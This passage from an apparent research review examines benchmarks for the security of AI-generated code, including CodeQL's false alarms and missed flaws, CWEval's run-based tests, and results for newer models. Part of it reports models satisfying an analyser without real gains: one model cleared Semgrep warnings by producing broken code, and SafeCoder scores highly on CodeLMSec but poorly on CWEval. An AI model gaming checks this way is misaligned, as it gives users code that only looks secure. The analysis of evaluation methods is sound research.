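HexaCoder's own results should be read more cautiously because it used CodeQL to select the vulnerable programs, help repair them, confirm the repairs, and score the trained models. A model could have learned to avoid the patterns CodeQL detects while still writing flaws CodeQL misses, and the score would not reflect those flaws.

The training programs and the benchmark prompts also come from the same search method. Hajipour and colleagues removed any training program that shared a function name or more than 75% of its tokens with a test prompt. This removes close copies, but a program for a similar task under another function name could remain.

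The hand-written prompts help separate these two problems. If HexaCoder's success depended mainly on the shared search method, its reductions should be smaller on prompts that people wrote. They are hardly smaller, at 58% to 74% on those prompts and 55% to 86% on CodeLMSec, so the shared method explains little of the improvement. The shared oracle remains a concern because CodeQL scored both sets.

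The counts for CodeGen-2B are mixed on whether the improvement extends to other flaws. On the hand-written prompts, the number of programs with one of the listed flaws fell from 190 to 19, but the number counted as "Other" rose from 30 to 39. Some of these may have lost a listed flaw and kept another one. On CodeLMSec, the "Other" count fell from 26 to 8.

PurpCode's high scores are less open to this objection. Liu and colleagues used Amazon's analyser CodeGuru to judge code security during training, whereas CodeQL scored the CodeLMSec answers. They also left CodeLMSec's programs out of their training data and found no heavy overlap between their training prompts and the benchmark. However, about 21,000 of their 69,000 basic code-security prompts work as CodeLMSec's do, by supplying a harmless piece of code that a model might continue with a flaw. PurpCode therefore had a lot of practice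 with this kind of task.

### The promised updates

*CodeLMSec Benchmark* announced a website that would regularly report on new models. It also raised the possibility of replacing the prompts from time to time, so that developers would not tune their models to a fixed set, on purpose or by accident. The website exists, as Hajipour reports in the thesis, but it lists only the five original models and describes the same 280 prompts.

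Later scores are spread across papers that use different settings, and the prompts have been public long enough that newer models may have been trained on them. To check for this, a tester can use FS-Code to generate a new set of prompts with the same selection rule, then run both sets under the same settings. If the model does much better on the public prompts while older models score about the same on both sets, it has probably learned from the public ones.

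## How far the CodeQL verdict can be trusted

CodeLMSec's scores count CodeQL reports, but CodeQL can flag safe programs and miss vulnerable ones. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, and recall is the share of vulnerable programs that are flagged. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 50 of them vulnerable, and an analyser flags 20, of which 19 are vulnerable. The analyser's precision is 19/20, or 95%, but its recall is only 19/50, or 38%. Checking the 20 reports would reveal only one mistake, even though 50% of the model's programs are vulnerable and the analyser flagged only 20%.

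### False alarms

Hajipour reports in the thesis that the CodeLMSec team checked 140 flagged programs by hand and confirmed the vulnerability in 135, a precision of 96.4%. If the 140 were a random sample, the true precision is very probably above 90%, so false alarms should not inflate the scores by much.

Liu and colleagues viewed CodeQL less favourably. They compared it with CodeGuru, the Amazon analyser they had used to train PurpCode, on answers to coding requests from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark. They concluded that CodeQL produces false positives for the flaws it reports most often, but they gave one example and no rate. In the example, o4-mini wrote a function that allows only one copy of a process to run at a time. The program keeps its lock in a global variable, which CodeQL wrongly reported under CWE-563, the category for values that are stored but never used.

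Both results can be true. CodeQL's most frequent report in that comparison, with 26 cases, was CWE-563, which covers unused variables. That is mostly a matter of code tidiness, and CodeLMSec does not target it. Liu and colleagues also used different prompts and models, and apparently a set of queries that includes code quality. A query for unused variables can often be wrong while the query for SQL injection is nearly always right, so a precision figure applies only to the queries and kind of code it was measured on.

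Some false alarms come from the task rather than the query. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) studied two simpler analysers, Semgrep and Bandit. In one of its benchmarks, the web server has to accept connections from outside its container. Semgrep flags that setting as a risk, which it can be, but the application is unreachable without it. CodeQL has the same difficulty with CodeLMSec's short programs because they don't show how they would be deployed.

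### Missed flaws

The CodeLMSec team checked only the programs CodeQL flagged, so the check measures precision and cannot show how many flaws CodeQL missed. Measuring recall requires examining the unflagged programs too. When Siddiq and Santos did this for Copilot, they found the intended flaw in 96 programs. CodeQL reported it in 24, so its recall was at most 25%.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) made a larger comparison in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, using 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. One trained reviewer labelled every program, a second labelled one per task, and an expert settled disagreements. By these labels, 39% of the programs were vulnerable.

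| Judged by | Programs judged secure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 61% | – | – |
| CodeQL | 80% | 67% | 34% |
| Semgrep | 60% | 52% | 54% |

CodeQL missed about two thirds of the vulnerable programs, so the code looked twice as safe as it was. Semgrep's total was almost exactly right, but only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. An analyser can therefore give the correct percentage of vulnerable programs for a model and still be wrong about a large share of the individual programs.

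The 67% precision is well below CodeLMSec's 96.4%, but the two figures were measured differently. The CodeLMSec team checked whether reported flaws were real, while Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked only for the flaw that each task targeted. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be correct reports of other flaws. GPT-4o had also criticised and revised its own code before the reviewers saw it, which probably removed some of the obvious flaws and left subtler ones. That would lower CodeQL's recall.

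CodeQL's recall must have been higher on the programs from the 2023 benchmark. It flagged 567 of ChatGPT's 1,000 Python programs. If 96.4% of those reports were right, CodeQL caught about 547 vulnerable programs, so its recall was at least 55% even if all 1,000 were vulnerable. The same calculation gives no useful minimum for a model with few flagged programs. CodeQL flagged only about 5% of PurpCode-32B's answers, and the other 95% could contain few flaws or many. Missed flaws are therefore a bigger problem for the models with the best scores.

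The way CodeLMSec chose its prompts may also raise CodeQL's recall. An opening written by GPT-4 counted as promising only if CodeQL flagged a completion, which favours tasks whose typical flaws CodeQL can detect. Lunghi and colleagues tested Semgrep and Bandit together on RiskyPy, a benchmark built in a similar way, and on SecEvalPlus, which was not. Among working programs, the analysers flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure ones on RiskyPy, depending on the model, but only 4% to 6% of those that failed a security test on SecEvalPlus.

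The analysers had high recall on RiskyPy, but they also flagged at least three quarters of all working programs there. A language model serving as judge rated between 39% and 52% of the flagged programs as safe. Using an analyser to select tasks can also select those on which it raises false alarms. The CodeLMSec team's hand check suggests that this was not a serious problem with CodeQL, but nobody has labelled a full set of CodeLMSec programs, both flagged and unflagged.

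Such labels could be disputed too. Firouzi and Ghafari's two reviewers, who had to look for one named flaw, agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means full agreement). Lunghi and colleagues instead asked two experienced software engineers whether each of 50 programs was secure at all. The engineers agreed on only 33, with a kappa of 0.36. One called 30 of the programs secure, and the other called 17 secure.

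#### Flaws without a working query

CodeQL cannot report a flaw for which it has no query. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, tested seven AI tools with 81 Python prompts aimed at 12 types of flaw. CodeQL found no instances of six of these types. It had no query for three of the six, apparently missing authentication, unrestricted file uploads and poorly protected credentials. The other three included SQL injection and unsafe deserialization, which CodeQL can detect, so the lack of findings could mean that the code was safe or that the queries missed the flaws. Morkonda and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for all six instead, but its error rate is uncertain and it was also one of the tools under test.

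In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, CodeGuru reported 11 of the 25 types on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, and CodeQL reported only 4. These counts come from one set of answers and are not a limit on what CodeQL can find. In the CodeLMSec experiments, CodeQL reported more than four of the listed types, including cross-site scripting, path traversal, SQL injection and out-of-bounds writes.

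Some of the difference also depends on what counts as a flaw. Liu and colleagues' example of a flaw CodeQL missed is a program that uses the outdated hash function SHA-1, but the prompt had asked for SHA-1. They also had a stake in the result, as Amazon's CodeGuru was their default analyser and Amazon funded their work. Still, the two analysers flagged similar shares of each model's answers but reported largely different types of flaw, which is a good reason to run more than one.

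An analyser's blind spots distort the score more when developers use the same analyser to improve the code and then to score it, as HexaCoder did with CodeQL. Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of passing analyser reports to a model, each on three models. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. When a separate judge assessed security, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only 2. Some of the code no longer contained the pattern that the analyser recognises but was still insecure, and some of it no longer worked.

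### Code that fails at its task

CodeQL does not check whether a program does what the prompt asked, so broken code can count as secure, as can a refusal. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, a small model kept repairing its code to clear Semgrep's warnings. The share of flagged programs fell from 74% to 1.4%, but 52% of the programs ended up unflagged and broken.

Liu and colleagues' results show how this can affect a ranking. They also scored their versions of Qwen2.5-14B on the Python part of CWEval, a benchmark that gives credit only for code that both works and resists an attack. One of these versions was trained with a third method, ProSec.

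| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Secure on CodeLMSec | Working and secure on CWEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.6% | 48% |
| SafeCoder | 97.9% | 20% |
| ProSec | 52.1% | 56% |
| PurpCode | 98.4% | 52% |

SafeCoder does very well on CodeLMSec but is by far the worst on CWEval. PurpCode's large gain on CodeLMSec shrinks to four percentage points on CWEval. The CWEval scores are all multiples of four, which fits a test of 25 tasks, so the original model, PurpCode and ProSec are probably only one or two tasks apart. SafeCoder is too far behind the others for the small number of tasks to explain its result.

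Hajipour answers this objection by saying that the CodeLMSec prompts do not define a task precisely enough to test. That is true of a prompt that consists of some imports, a function name and a comment such as "get the input from the request and log it as an error". A tester could not tell which input the function should read or what it should return. The prompts are vague because the method lets a model invent the tasks. This vagueness explains why CodeLMSec has no functional tests, but the scores still cannot distinguish secure code from useless code.

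The CodeLMSec paper recommends a separate test such as HumanEval, but this only partly solves the problem. Such a test can reveal that a model has become bad at programming in general, as it did with SafeCoder. But it uses different tasks, so it cannot show whether the secure programs also work. Even if both tests used the same tasks, two separate averages would not show how many programs are both secure and working. If 70% of a model's programs work and 60% are secure, anywhere from 30% to 60% could be both.

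### How CWEval runs the code

CWEval has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 types of flaw. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, the model receives the start of a source file with the imports, the function header and a comment on the intended behaviour. This is similar to a CodeLMSec prompt, but the comment describes the behaviour precisely enough to test it. The standard prompt does not mention security. CWEval then runs the completed program on two sets of tests, one for the intended behaviour and one with an input designed to trigger the flaw. Each task also comes with two reference solutions, one that works but is insecure and one that works and is secure, which shows that the task can be solved securely.

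One of the Python tasks involves log injection, where the function has to write a message to a log with the time in front. Most models write something like the first version below. The second is an illustration of a safe one:

```python
# Works, but keeps any line breaks in the message
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"

# Works, and always produces a single line
clean = msg.replace("\r", " ").replace("\n", " ")
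entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {clean}"
```

With an ordinary message, both versions write the same entry and pass the functional test. If the message contains a line break followed by a fake entry, the unsafe version writes two lines and the safe version writes one. CodeQL would have to infer this difference by tracing the data through the code, whereas CWEval runs the code and checks the result. A program fails the security test only if it misbehaves when run, which removes most of the doubt about false alarms. A function that does nothing fails the functional test and gets no credit.

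Two other benchmarks also run the code. BaxBench has models write complete web backends, starts each one in a container, tests its functions and then attacks the running server. The attacks succeed against about half of the applications that work. SeCodePLT covers 44 categories of risk and classifies each program as failing, working but insecure, or working and secure.

Attack results are misleading without a check that the applications still work. When Lunghi and colleagues passed Semgrep's alerts to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash as it wrote BaxBench applications, the share of applications that their attacks broke into fell from 32% to 22%. But the model had often removed the network setting that made the server reachable, so the attacks had nothing to connect to. The share of applications that both worked and were safe fell from 39% to 29%.

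### What newer models do on CWEval

In October 2026, researchers led by a group at Ruhr University Bochum published the largest study of this kind so far, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*. They tested 32 models from seven families, covering three releases of each family and including smaller versions where they existed. Each model wrote 100 programs for every CWEval task, 380,800 in total. They compared the share of programs that work with the share that work and are secure. The difference, which they call the functionality-security gap, is the share that would pass ordinary tests but still be open to the attack.

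| Family | First and newest large model | Change in the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) |

In every family, the newest large model writes more code that is both working and secure than the first one did, but some of its working code still fails the security test. Among the newest models, the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that also pass the security test ranges from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's gap hardly changed because both shares rose by about the same amount, the first from 69% to 94% and the second from roughly 38% to 66%.

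Nearly every model, old or new, still leaves most of its working programs open to log injection and to HTTP response splitting, where line breaks in user input let an attacker add headers to a web server's reply. Each fix takes only one step, so the models can probably write it. GPT-5 avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, but OpenAI's next release lost part of that gain.

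Newer models also introduced flaws that their predecessors had avoided. In one task, a program searches a text for a pattern supplied by the user. Earlier models used a plain text search. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the pattern as a regular expression, which is written in a small search language. This makes the search more powerful, but it also lets an attacker supply a pattern that can keep the computer busy for a very long time.

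The programming language and the code supplied in the prompt also affect how often programs are insecure. When a task calls for checking a cryptographic signature, 73% of the working Go programs are insecure but only 4% of the Python ones, because the usual Python library won't run unless the programmer names an algorithm. When a task tests for unsafe deserialization, 80% of the working Python programs are insecure, because the prompt imports an unsafe loader for data files and most models use it. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none are. This fits the earlier finding by Pearce and colleagues that Copilot follows patterns in the surrounding code, and it means a score depends a good deal on the imports in the prompt.

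The study leaves out Claude and Llama, which an earlier study covered, and it tests many types of flaw with only one or two tasks. CWEval is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in some models' training data. That could exaggerate the improvement, but it would not explain the flaws that persist.

### What it costs to run the code

To test for a new flaw, CodeLMSec needs a CodeQL query and four short examples, and the model then writes as many prompts as the tester wants. Each CWEval task needs a precise description, functional tests, an attack and two reference solutions. The tests can contain mistakes, and the Bochum group had to correct three before using them. Because each task takes this much work, CWEval has 119 tasks, while a CodeLMSec search can produce thousands of different programs. With so few tasks, a single one can shift a model's Python score by four points.

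Passing a security test also shows only that the program withstood the attacks someone thought of. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program GPT-4o often wrote that is meant to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. A test that tries to redirect them to evil.com would find nothing wrong. But an attacker may get past the check with the address `example.com@evil.com`, which a browser treats as the site evil.com with "example.com" as the user name. CodeQL and Semgrep did not flag the program either, and the reviewers found the flaw by reading the code.
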